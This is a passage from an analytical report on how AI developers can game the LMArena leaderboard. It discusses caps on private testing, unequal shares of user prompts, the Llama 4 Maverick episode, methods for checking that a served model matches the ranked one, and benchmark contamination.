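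This evidence supports committing to a choice in advance more directly than it supports publishing every result. The researchers had to name their outcome before seeing the data, much as You-Rank-We-Rank makes a developer name its best model before the votes show which one ranks highest.

The record on publishing results is less encouraging. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covered 4,209 trials whose results were due under the US law. Sponsors had reported results for 64% of the trials (2,686) and met the deadline for 41% (1,722). The researchers thought weak enforcement was the likely reason.

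Late reporting would be less of a problem on Arena than in drug trials, where the sponsor holds the data and a regulator has to make it hand over the results. Arena runs every battle itself, so it already has every score and could publish the whole list without any help from developers. But the law requires drug sponsors to report their results, whereas Arena would have to choose to impose disclosure on its own customers.

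A large drug trial takes years and needs many patients, so a company can't easily run ten in secret and register only the best. A developer can make ten variants of a model far more cheaply and compare them on its own computers, so a register of Arena's tests would miss much more of the selection than a register of drug trials does.

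## Would a cap on private testing help?

A cap would limit how many private variants a developer could test, while disclosure alone would allow any number as long as the results were public. Alongside disclosure, Singh and colleagues want Arena to set a strict, published limit for every developer, and they suggest three variants at once as an example.

A cap on how many variants a developer can test privately has two aims. It gives the developer fewer chances of a lucky score and less scope to pick the variant that best suits Arena's voters. It also reduces the number of user prompts the developer collects, so the data should be shared more evenly among developers.

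Arena already limits private testing but doesn't publish the limit. It lets developers test multiple variants "subject to our system's constraints", so outsiders can't tell how many variants a developer can test or whether every developer has the same limit.

### Three at once or three in total?

A developer can get around a cap on simultaneous tests by testing variants in successive batches. If each variant needs a week to collect votes, a developer testing three at a time could test 27 in nine weeks, which is as many as the study attributed to Meta on the main leaderboard. In six months it could test 78. It could also use each week's results to design the next week's variants, which a developer testing all 27 together could not do.

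Singh and colleagues also describe a stricter rule that caps the number of private variants for each model launch. Developers could no longer get more tests by waiting, but they might release a minor update just to get three more. A yearly cap would prevent that, although it would be much tighter for a company that releases a model every month than for one that releases a single model.

In the earlier illustration, cutting the number of variants from 27 to 3 lowered the gain from 46 points to 19 when the variants really differed. Of the 27 points lost, 7 came from luck and 20 came from finding variants that voters preferred. The value of a cap therefore depends mainly on whether those 20 points reflect better answers or overfitting to the leaderboard.

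If luck is the only worry, collecting more votes per variant would work about as well as a cap. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* projects that the best of 27 variants would gain about 10 points by chance if each had 3,464 votes, the median at launch on the live leaderboard. The best of three identical variants with 1,000 votes each would gain about 9. But the 27 variants would need more than 90,000 votes in total, compared with 3,000 for the three.

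A published cap would also help readers judge a lead. Yang and Chen calculated how many hidden variants it would take to make luck a plausible explanation for a lead on the Open LLM Leaderboard. On an older version of that leaderboard, the top model's lead held up with 17 hidden variants under one set of assumptions and 8 under a stricter set, but not with 27 under either. The third-placed model's lead did not hold up with three. Readers who knew that nobody had tested more than three variants could accept the first lead and doubt the second without seeing any private scores.

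### Who receives the users' data?

Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the users' data from the number of battles its models had played. Google received 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4%. All 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

Arena objected that open models were at 40.9% in its official statistics, and that the study had reached a much lower figure by leaving out open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. But the study's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so the two sides mostly disagree about which models to call open.

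Many open-weight models come from large companies, so shares by developer are more informative. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the data, 68 times as much as a group of academic and non-profit labs that included the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley.

These shares understate how many prompts a large developer could have seen. Each battle sends one prompt to two models, but the shares add up to 100%, so they count model appearances rather than distinct prompts. A developer with 20% of appearances could have seen prompts from up to 40% of battles.

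A developer that tests more private variants collects more user prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%, so each extra variant brought in slightly more than the first. The share can't keep rising at that rate, because 27 variants would then collect more prompts than users submitted, and Arena's policy reserves at least 20% of battles for public models. Still, a developer limited to three variants would collect far fewer prompts than one with ten.

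A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt the model answers. At the time of the study, if the model ran on another company's servers, the developer could request only 20% of the data from the model's battles.

However, a cap on private variants would not limit the data that developers collect through their public models. In early 2025, the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI each appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while Reka's highest figure was 3.3%. A company whose public model appears that often doesn't need many private variants to collect prompts.

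### Does the data raise a model's score?

To measure how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. All three had the same amount of training, but Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. They tested each version on ArenaHard, where an OpenAI model judged its answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

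| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which Singh and colleagues report as a 112% gain. They concluded that Arena data improves performance on Arena-style prompts without making a model better in general. But MMLU is a poor test of general improvement, because training on conversations could make a model better at drafting emails or explaining code without raising its exam score. A set of open-ended prompts from people who don't use Arena would have shown more clearly whether the model had overfitted.

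Arena objects that the win rates don't show a gain on the live leaderboard, because they come from a fixed test with no human votes. The paper relies on ArenaHard's correlation with Arena's rankings and on earlier research in which AI judges tended to agree with people. Singh and colleagues also call their estimate conservative, because they did not try to find the best training settings and think some companies may have five to ten times as much Arena data.

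The correlation may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena conversations, because the model could learn to please the AI judge more than it pleases people. If the win rates did hold in live battles, they would equal a gain of about 200 points under the Arena formula, but nobody has shown an effect that large with human voters. The researchers could have found out by entering the three versions on Arena as private variants.

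The experiment makes it plausible that the data helps, and suggests that the first portion helps most. Raising the data's share from 0% to 30% added 19 percentage points to the win rate, while raising it from 30% to 70% added only 7. If the same holds for the total amount of data, taking some away from Google would lower its score only slightly, while giving a small laboratory its first large batch would raise that laboratory's score much more.

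### Sharing battles more evenly

Singh and colleagues therefore pair the cap with two proposals about public models. One is to choose the models for each battle by how much the result would improve the rankings. Chiang and colleagues had already published such a rule when they described Arena's method in 2024:

$$P(\text{pair}) \propto \sqrt{\frac{v}{n}} - \sqrt{\frac{v}{n+1}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of battles a pair of models has already had, and $v$ is the estimated variance of the pair's results. The formula measures how much one more battle would reduce the uncertainty. If two pairs have the same variance, one that has had 100 battles is about 31 times as likely to be chosen as one that has had 1,000. The formula does not include the developer's size, but a company that keeps releasing models would still get many battles because each new model starts with none.

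Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), a public model's chance of appearing instead rose with both its score and the uncertainty of that score. Arena defended showing the best models more often, saying this gave visitors better answers. It also reweights the votes so that uneven sampling doesn't bias the scores, but reweighting doesn't change who collects the prompts.

The current policy describes a model's chance of being chosen for a battle as "typically uniform", with adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and visitors' experience. Uniform sampling helps a small laboratory with one model that Arena used to show rarely. It also makes a developer's share of the data depend largely on how many public models it has in battles, so a company with ten still gets about ten times as much data as a company with one.

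The other proposal from Singh and colleagues is to retire the bottom 30% of open-weight, open-source and proprietary models, with each group ranked separately, once the scores have settled. Retired models stop appearing in battles and so stop collecting data. The researchers found that 205 of 243 public models had almost disappeared from battles, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. Retirement rates differed modestly between groups, at about 88% for open-weight models, 89% for open-source models and 80% for proprietary ones. Under the proposal, visitors would get some weaker answers, since Arena would keep a few open models that score below the proprietary models it retires.

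Retirement can also distort the scores of the models that remain. In one simulation, Singh and colleagues had four models compete while the prompts gradually shifted from one kind of task to another. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. When the researchers removed D halfway through, B ended up ranked too high because it kept its early wins against D and missed the later battles it would probably have lost. Equal retirement rates wouldn't prevent this, but retiring fewer models would make it less common. Arena now publishes a list of retired models, which at least lets outsiders check for the problem.

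### Limiting what each test reveals

An operator could limit what a developer learns from each test instead of limiting the number of tests. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a method of this kind for machine-learning competitions in which teams repeatedly submit answers to the same hidden test. Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers, and a team that collects enough of this information can raise its score without improving its model.

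Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, simulated an extreme case with 1,000 yes-or-no questions. An attacker submitted sets of random guesses, kept those that scored above 50% and reversed the answers in the others. It then answered each question by majority vote among the sets. Within 1,000 submissions, the score rose from 50% to about 80%, although the attacker knew nothing about the subject.

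The Ladder blocks this by withholding most scores:

1. The operator picks a step size, such as 1 percentage point, and stores each team's best published score.
2. When a team submits new answers, the operator marks them privately.
3. If the new score beats the stored one by more than the step, the operator rounds it to the nearest step, publishes it and stores it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, the operator shows the old score again.

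Suppose a team's first submission scores 71.3%, and the operator publishes 71%. The second scores 71.6%, which is less than a full point above 71%, so the team sees 71% again and can't tell whether it improved slightly or got worse. The third scores 72.4%, and the operator publishes 72%.

With a step of one point, a team can see at most about 100 improvements, however many times it submits. That leaves relatively few possible histories of feedback for the team to exploit. Blum and Hardt used this to prove that, for a suitable step size, the gap between the published score and the team's true best is very likely to be at most of the order of

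$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ the number of test questions. On an ordinary leaderboard, an attacker can produce an error of the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 4,000 questions, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the attacker's possible error by 10 but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 13%.

Honest teams seem to lose little, since the rankings barely changed when Blum and Hardt applied a version that sets its own step size to 1,785 real submissions from a contest on the competition site Kaggle. But the method needs a large test. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that allows severe overfitting when the sample is small. Zheng also showed that the version that sets its own step size is open to attack, and that the number of test questions needed grows in proportion to the number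 of accounts a team controls. A team that opens a new account for every submission learns at least as much as it would on an ordinary leaderboard.

The guarantee doesn't carry over directly to Arena because it assumes a fixed set of questions with known answers, which makes a team's new and old scores comparable. On Arena, each variant is tested with different prompts, voters and opponents, and its score can shift when other models join. Arena also has no hidden answer key to reconstruct, and withholding the score would not stop the developer from training on the prompts, which it sees anyway.

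Arena could still borrow the idea by telling a developer only whether a new variant had clearly beaten its previous best. With 1,000 votes on each variant, a 30-point lead would count as clear, since one of two identical variants would beat the other by that much only about 3 times in 100. But only 26 points separated first place from tenth on Arena in November 2026, so developers would miss most of the improvements they care about. Arena would also have to stop sharing the votes from private tests, because developers could use them to calculate the scores themselves.

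### Did repeated testing cause overfitting in the past?

Kaggle's contests offer the best historical evidence that repeated testing may do less harm than the theory suggests. Teams see their scores on one part of a test, and their scores on another, hidden part decide the winner. If teams overfit the visible part, they should score higher on it than on the hidden part.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores across 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They found little overfitting, even in a contest with more than 35,000 submissions. For the best entries, it typically changed accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. The contests with large gaps usually had very small tests (one had only 90 visible examples) or had not split the test at random. The researchers suggested 10,000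 examples as a reasonable minimum and questioned whether limits on reusing a test make results more reliable.

Later work broadly supports this. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that visible and hidden scores generally move together, though with considerable variation. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), which argues for using competitions to evaluate AI, notes that the 2019 result surprised the researchers who reported it.

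These results count against the assumption that many tests must ruin a leaderboard, but they are weaker evidence about a cap on Arena. As Blum and Hardt note, Kaggle restricted how often teams could submit, so the results come from a site that already had a kind of cap. Kaggle's teams also knew that the hidden scores would decide the winner, which gave them a reason not to chase the visible ones, whereas developers on Arena are competing for the visible score.

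An effect that is negligible on Kaggle could also matter on Arena. Between evenly matched models, 1 percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 Arena points, which was the gap between first and second place in November 2026. And Kaggle drew both parts of its tests from the same source, so Roelofs and colleagues could not detect the kind of overfitting that most worries Arena's critics, where a model improves with one site's visitors but not with anyone else. They thought differences between the test and later use might be a bigger problem than reusing the test.

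### Who would lose under a cap?

A limit of three private variants would have affected few developers in early 2025. According to the study, only Meta, Google, Amazon and Cohere tested more than three on the main leaderboard in those months, and Cohere entered its four for its experiments.

A cap would deprive some developers of useful feedback. A company might want to compare several ways of making a model less wordy or better at Russian, and Arena's visitors can judge the results better than most benchmarks can. Large companies can instead pay raters or try variants on their own customers, but a small laboratory may have no other way to reach thousands of users. A very low cap could therefore hurt a small developer with several serious candidates more than it would hurt a large one.

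An equal cap is also tighter for a large company. Google would have to divide three tests between its Gemini and Gemma families, while a start-up could use all three on its only model. Singh and colleagues accept this because Arena can't check which model is behind a developer's connection. If each type or size of model had its own allowance, a developer could describe its fourth large variant as a small one.

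The definition of a variant has the same problem. A developer could register one private variant and secretly send its battles to ten different models. If the data it gets back includes the votes, the developer could work out a score for each model. With 3,000 votes in total, each model would have about 300, enough for a noisy but useful comparison. Entering variants through partner companies would defeat both a cap and disclosure, so Arena would have to count every variant a developer built or paid for.

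Arena could avoid some of these disputes by capping private votes instead of variants. A developer with 10,000 votes per launch would collect the same number of conversations whether it divided the votes among three variants or ten, openly or behind one label. This would limit the data more reliably than a cap on variants but would do less about luck. The best of ten identical variants with 1,000 votes each gains about 17 points by chance, while the best of three sharing the same 10,000 votes gains about 5. To remove that gain, Arena would also need to score the released model only on fresh votes.

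## Should the ranked model have to be the one the public can use?

A developer could publish every variant it tested and stay within a cap on private tests, yet still enter one model on the leaderboard and release another to the public. Meta entered one version of Llama 4 and released a different one in April 2025. Arena has since adopted rules against this, but they work only if someone can tell whether two models are the same.

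### What happened with Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and the larger Maverick, over the weekend of 5–6 April 2025. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that Maverick soon reached second place on Arena. Slashdot's *Meta Got Caught Gaming AI Benchmarks* adds that only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher, and that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality".

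Anyone could download Maverick's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the version on Arena had different weights. Meta disclosed this in its launch post, which, according to Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, attributed the Arena score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version" without explaining further.

Testers soon noticed that Maverick behaved differently on Arena than elsewhere, even when they used the system prompt Meta recommended. On 8 April LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles, including the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the answers as longer and more heavily formatted than usual, with frequent emoticons. Beebom's reviewer was baffled that voters kept preferring wordy answers that were often wrong, though this was one journalist's impression,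 not a count.

LMArena then tested the version that Meta had published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. By 12 April it was in 32nd place, 30 places below the experimental version. It ranked behind older models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model*. The Decoder cautioned that the gaps between models were often small, so the fall in points was probably less dramatic than the fall in rank.

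Style control, Arena's correction for length and formatting, would not have exposed the problem. It moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth. The score dropped from 1417 to 1307, but scores from separate calculations aren't directly comparable, so the change in rank is more informative. The correction doesn't cover a friendly tone or emoticons, and the experimental version may also have been better in ways unrelated to style.

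Meta told The Verge that it experimented with many versions and that the one it entered on Arena was optimised for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He blamed the uneven quality on companies that were still getting the new models to run properly. That could explain poor results elsewhere in the first few days, but not the difference on Arena, because the version there was not the one released to the public.

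In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and promised to update the policy. But heise online points out that no rule specifically forbade custom versions, and that Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental". LMArena shares some of the blame because it put that entry in its public ranking.

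### How Arena's rules have changed

LMArena's September 2025 policy, published five months after the Llama 4 launch, allowed only publicly available models onto the leaderboard. A model qualified if people could download its weights, pay for access through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model), or use it in a public service such as ChatGPT. The policy didn't require developers to confirm that the model they had tested privately was the one they released.

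Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the version of 30 April, added that confirmation as part of a new route called early release. Arena can now publish a model's score before the general launch if visitors can already chat with the model on Arena and the developer does the following:

1. It announces publicly that the model will be generally available within two weeks of the score.
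2. It confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release.
3. It keeps the model accessible for at least 30 days.

If the developer misses the deadline, releases a different model or withdraws access early, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The policy archived in October 2026 keeps these conditions but narrows who can enter.

| | September 2025 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
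|---|---|---|---|
| Models allowed | Available to the public | Available to the public, or an early release | First-party models available worldwide, or an early release |
| Written confirmation for early releases | No such route | Required | Required |
| Deadline for general release | No such route | Two weeks after the score | Two weeks after the score |
| Minimum access after launch | None stated | 30 days | 30 days |
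| Developer may choose a system prompt | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |

Under the 2026 rules, Meta would have had to release the experimental Maverick within two weeks or lose its place on the leaderboard. But Maverick would still have held second place through the launch and most of the publicity. The penalty also ends as soon as Arena can test the released model, which Arena would have wanted to do anyway.

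The written confirmation also applies only to early releases. A developer can test a model anonymously, launch it, and receive a preliminary score based largely on the earlier votes. Arena doesn't explicitly require written confirmation then, although those votes are useful only if the launched model matches the tested one. Extending the requirement to every model with votes from before its launch would close this gap with almost no extra work.

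### How to check that two models match

If a developer gives Arena the weights of an open-weight model for a private test, Arena can later check that they match the published files by comparing hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one number in the file changes the code. Arena can also run the published files on its own computers and rank the model on new votes, so it doesn't have to trust the developer's connection.

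Closed models are harder to check because the leaderboard operator sees only their answers. The developer can give each fixed version a dated name, such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101, so everyone knows which version they are asking for. But outsiders still have to trust that the model behind the name stays the same.

Comparing one answer with another doesn't establish whether the public model is the one that was ranked, because models choose their words partly at random. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) switched that randomness off and compared their own copies of two open models with the copies that commercial services ran. Across 100 prompts, they never got an exact match, because differences in hardware and software were enough to change the text.

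Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare whole sets of answers. In their main experiments they took 25 fragments of Wikipedia text, asked two sources to continue each one about 10 times, and counted how many tokens (words or pieces of words) two answers had in common at the same position. Their test statistic is

$$D = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

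Here $\bar{k}_{PP}$ is the average number of matches between two answers from source P, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ is the same for source Q, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ is the average when one answer comes from each. Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 of 50 positions on average, but answers from different sources match at only 9. Then $D$ is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9, or 6. If both sources ran the same model, $D$ would be close to zero. To see how large $D$ can get by chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sources many times and recalculate $D$ each time.

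With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that had a hidden watermark in their text or had been quantized (their weights stored less precisely to save computing power). It also detected extra training more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. That is encouraging for cases like Llama 4, where a developer tunes a model for chat.

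Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services, run by nine companies, that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the published weights, and some of these differed as much as a different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. (The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test.) So the operator has to check the hosting company as well as the weights. Arena lists some versions of ByteDance's image model Seedream 4 separately because another company hosts them.

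Cai and colleagues were less optimistic, because they considered companies that try to avoid detection. When a company served a quantized model for only a fifth of requests, the same test did no better than chance. On smaller models, it detected quantization less than 20% of the time even when every request went to the quantized model. A company could also recognise familiar test questions and send only those to the model it claims to serve.

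They saw more promise in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that can certify which software and weights are running. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that its private and public versions are identical without revealing the weights. The slowdown was modest. With 64 simultaneous requests to a small Llama model, output fell by about 3%, and the first token took 16% longer to arrive. But developers would have to agree to use the hardware, and everyone would have to trust its manufacturer.

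*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer, cheaper test of whether a service is providing the model it claims to. The auditor sends five simple prompts, such as a request to pick a number at random from a list, 50 times each. The auditor then compares the replies with 1,000 stored replies per prompt from a trusted source. This works because the most common answers differ between models. The researchers tried every pairing of 16 recent models. For the four models they studied in more detail, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost 0.3 to 4.8 US cents per audit.

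The test is almost too sensitive for Arena's purpose. The same model often failed after minor changes to its settings, such as adding a neutral system prompt or shortening the maximum answer. With larger changes, such as a new persona, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol failed every time. A failure is therefore a reason to ask the developer what changed, but it doesn't prove that the developer swapped the model. A pass doesn't prove honesty either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test from Gao and colleagues to unofficial resellers of AI models, warns that a pass covers only the sampled prompts.

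Arena is better placed than most auditors to check whether the two versions match, because it can test the private variant before release and buy access to the public version afterwards like any other customer. It could hide repeated test prompts among ordinary battles, where the developer would struggle to recognise them. It would have to collect the private variant's answers before the private test ended, because the variant might not be available later. Arena's policy provides for removing a model that differs from the public version, but doesn't describe how Arena would detect the difference.

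### When the name stays the same but the product changes

A model can match its tested version on launch day and change a month later. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 model connections from 10 companies every hour for more than four months. Each time, they sent a short prompt and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the most likely first tokens of its reply. At one hosting company, Fireworks, they detected 9 changes across 14 connections, or about 2.2 per connection per year. At another, Chutes, the rate was 0.8. Some of the detected changes may have been to hardware or software rather than the weights.

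Hourly checks of this kind would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. But only 23% of the working connections on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, reveal the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) does without them by finding prompts where a tiny change in the model can greatly alter the output. Its method worked on connections from 34 companies. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses one fixed set of prompts for every model, so the operator doesn't have to search for new ones each time.

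LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an older version of Arena's rules, required companies that offered other developers' models to keep those models unchanged while they were on the leaderboard. The current policy doesn't require this of anyone. Arena sometimes uses dates to distinguish versions. In March 2026, for example, it renamed an older entry "grok-imagine-image (20260207)" and kept the undated name for the latest version. If a model changed during testing, Arena could also discard the votes from before the change. It dropped Claude Fable 5's early votes from four leaderboards in July, though that isn't evidence that the model had changed.

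Products that use a router, which is software that chooses a model for each prompt, are harder to check. A router might send simple questions to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive one. Miao and colleagues could estimate how much of the traffic went to a second model. In simulations where each model answered half the requests, their estimate was typically off by about 6 percentage points with 50 replies to each question, and by 3 with 200. But they assumed that the split was the same for every prompt. A real router might send all five of their easy questions to the cheap model, and the auditor would not learn which model answers difficult ones.

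A developer could also set its router to use the expensive model more often on Arena than for ordinary customers. Each model would be identical to the released one, but the public would get a worse mix. For products that use a router, the written confirmation would need to cover the router and its settings as well as the models.

Many recent models let the user choose an effort level, which controls how much computing the model does before it answers. In September and October 2026, Arena added Claude Opus 5.5 to its web-development leaderboard at "max" effort, its text leaderboard at "high" and its search leaderboard at "medium". The labels show which setting earned each score, but people who use a free app with a lower setting, or who can't afford the highest one, won't know how the model scores at their setting unless Arena tests it there too.

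A system prompt can change a model's manner without changing its weights. A developer could instruct its model to be friendly and use plenty of headings only on Arena, and the weights would still pass a hash check. Until at least April 2026, Arena's rules expressly let developers choose a system prompt for public models. That line had been removed by October, but the policy doesn't forbid the practice or describe what Arena does now. Publishing the exact prompt beside each score would let users reproduce the ranked version and judge how much of its appeal came from the instructions.

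A coding score may also depend on the harness, the software that lets a model run programs, edit files and try again after a mistake. Arena names the harness in some OpenAI entries on its coding leaderboard, as in "gpt-5.6-sol-xhigh (codex-harness)". This is sensible because the score is for the model and harness together, and a company that uses the same model in its own software may get quite different results.

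### What the rule costs

Waiting for votes on the released model would delay its score, but probably not by much if the model is well known. LMArena announced on 8 April 2025 that it would add the public version of Maverick, and the model had a rank by 12 April. A small laboratory's model might take longer to get a score if it appeared in fewer battles. Releasing the score early avoids the delay, but the public then has to trust the developer's promise for up to two weeks.

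The rule allows previews unless they are open only to selected customers and the developer has not committed to a general release. Arena added several models with "preview" in their names during 2026, and in April it renamed "trinity-large" as "trinity-large-preview" for clarity. Excluding the restricted previews means that Arena's visitors lose an early look at models that may never reach the market, although they can still try them under anonymous names in private tests.

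The October wording is harder on regional developers. A company whose service is open only to users in one country no longer qualifies for the leaderboard unless it publishes the weights, even if its model is excellent in the local language. But the wording probably also stops a developer from satisfying the rule by releasing its Arena version in one small market and selling a different model elsewhere. A separate list for regional models would keep their scores visible without presenting the models as available to everyone.

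Restricting the leaderboard to first-party models similarly deprives users of an independent comparison of products they might well want to buy. The older policy admitted services built on other companies' models if they disclosed which models they used. Excluding these services makes Arena's job easier because they can change their underlying models without telling anyone.

Even under perfect enforcement, developers could game the ranking in one permitted way, by releasing the leaderboard-tuned version to everyone. Meta could have published the experimental Maverick's weights and kept second place. Its customers would then have received the long answers and emoticons, and some would have chosen another model. The risk of losing customers discourages this tactic, but only if the customers' tastes differ from those of Arena's voters and the developer has no other model to sell them. A large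 company could offer the tuned version as a separate chat product, keep it available for the required 30 days, and sell its business customers something else.

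## Do rotating hidden prompts stop developers tuning to the test?

A developer that releases its leaderboard-tuned model to everyone doesn't break any rule, so the remaining defence is to make the tuning harder. Rotating the prompts should help, because a developer can't prepare answers to questions it hasn't seen.

Leaderboards can rotate prompts in two ways. On Arena, visitors type new prompts every day. With a sealed set, the operator collects prompts beforehand, keeps them secret and replaces them on a schedule, perhaps every three months. Either way, a developer gains little by memorising individual prompts, but it can still learn which topics come up and what voters like. If a quarter of this month's prompts are about code, roughly a quarter of next month's probably will be too, and voters who liked headings in March will probably like them in April.

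*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls it benchleaking when a test's own questions enter a model's training data, and benchmaxxing when a developer tunes to a test without training on its questions, for example by practising on similar material. In the paper's clearest case of benchleaking, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, together with their reference solutions, although none of that text was in its input. When the researchers marked every leaked example wrong across 20 benchmarks, the model's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of four models to last.

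Fresh questions would have prevented most of that, but they do less against benchmaxxing. The researchers also ran two coding agents on 89 familiar tasks and on versions with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Modest changes can therefore expose narrow tuning, though the changed tasks may also have been harder. A sealed set built the same way every quarter would expose less of this tuning.

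Developers can overfit to a benchmark without trying to game it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out that when many teams try to improve their scores on one benchmark, they develop techniques that suit it.

### How new are Arena's prompts?

Singh and colleagues checked this with 197,217 single-turn conversations that reached Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing repeated prompts cut the total by 20.1% on average and by 26.5% in March 2025. Cohere was testing several variants in March, so if Arena ever paired two of them, Cohere would have logged the same prompt twice.

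Prompts that repeat from one month to the next matter more for tuning. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. The figure rises to 9% with near-duplicates, those scoring above 0.95 for similarity of meaning on a scale where 1 means identical.

LMArena's *How Many User Prompts are New?* examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. Using a looser threshold of 0.7, LMArena expected 70–80% of prompts to be fresh in the long run. Many of the repeats were greetings (2.1% of the data was some version of "hi") or came from one user asking the same thing several times in a row. Others were favourite trick questions, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry". Visitors often ask new models these questions, and LMArena saw a large drop in fresh prompts in the week of one model update.

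If a developer recognised 9% of next month's prompts and had prepared answers that won 80% of those battles instead of 50%, its overall win rate against an equal rival would rise to 52.7%, a gain of about 19 Arena points. This is close to a worst case. Arena strengthened its filter for repeats in July 2025 and now keeps only a limited number of samples of the most frequent prompts (the top 0.5%). The greetings and the strawberry question therefore have little effect on scores, but prompts that recur only a few times still count in full.

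The mix of topics and languages changes more slowly than the individual prompts. Singh and colleagues found that languages other than English grew from 23.9% of prompts in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian grew from 1% to 15.7% in the 20 months to December 2024. A developer can follow such changes if it receives Arena's prompts every month, but not if it relies on an old public release. Live rotation therefore still favors the developers that collect the most data.

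The mix of prompts is also peculiar to Arena. In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. A developer could train on more science fiction and less medieval poetry without lowering its Arena score.

### Why a hidden set gets old

An operator that tests a closed model has to send each prompt to the developer's servers, where the developer can log it. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues point out that an AI developer can keep a perfect copy of the whole test, whereas candidates in a school exam remember little of it and rarely spread it widely.

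Suppose an operator uses a secret set of 1,000 prompts to test 12 closed models from six developers. After one round, all six developers have every prompt, although nobody has published any. On an ordinary benchmark they would still lack the answer key, but a preference leaderboard has no key, so a developer could pay people to write or choose answers they like and train on those.

A hidden set therefore becomes less secret as more developers' models answer it, however new it is. The machine-learning conference ICLR announced a session on private, constantly refreshed benchmarks with the claim that "contamination becomes impossible by design" if a model has never seen the test. That holds the first time a closed model is tested, but not for its successor if the operator reuses the prompts.

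Some developers promise not to train on customers' data, but outsiders can't verify this. Operators can run open-weight models on their own computers, so the prompts never reach the developer. For closed models, they can use an account the developer doesn't recognise, or mix the test prompts with decoys. They can also refuse to rank a model whose developer may already have logged the prompts, as SEAL does.

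New questions can also be contaminated. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) warns that recent publication alone doesn't establish that a test set is uncontaminated, and overlap can be in meaning as well as exact wording. Operators therefore achieve little rotation by rewording old prompts.

### When does secrecy discourage gaming?

Truong and colleagues review several economic models of this problem. In one, Braverman and Garg (2020) studied people who can pay to change how they appear to a classifier, and found that the best classifier, counting both its accuracy and what people spend on those changes, has to include some randomness. Truong and colleagues compare such a classifier to a hidden, changing test, on which the same model can get a different score each time.

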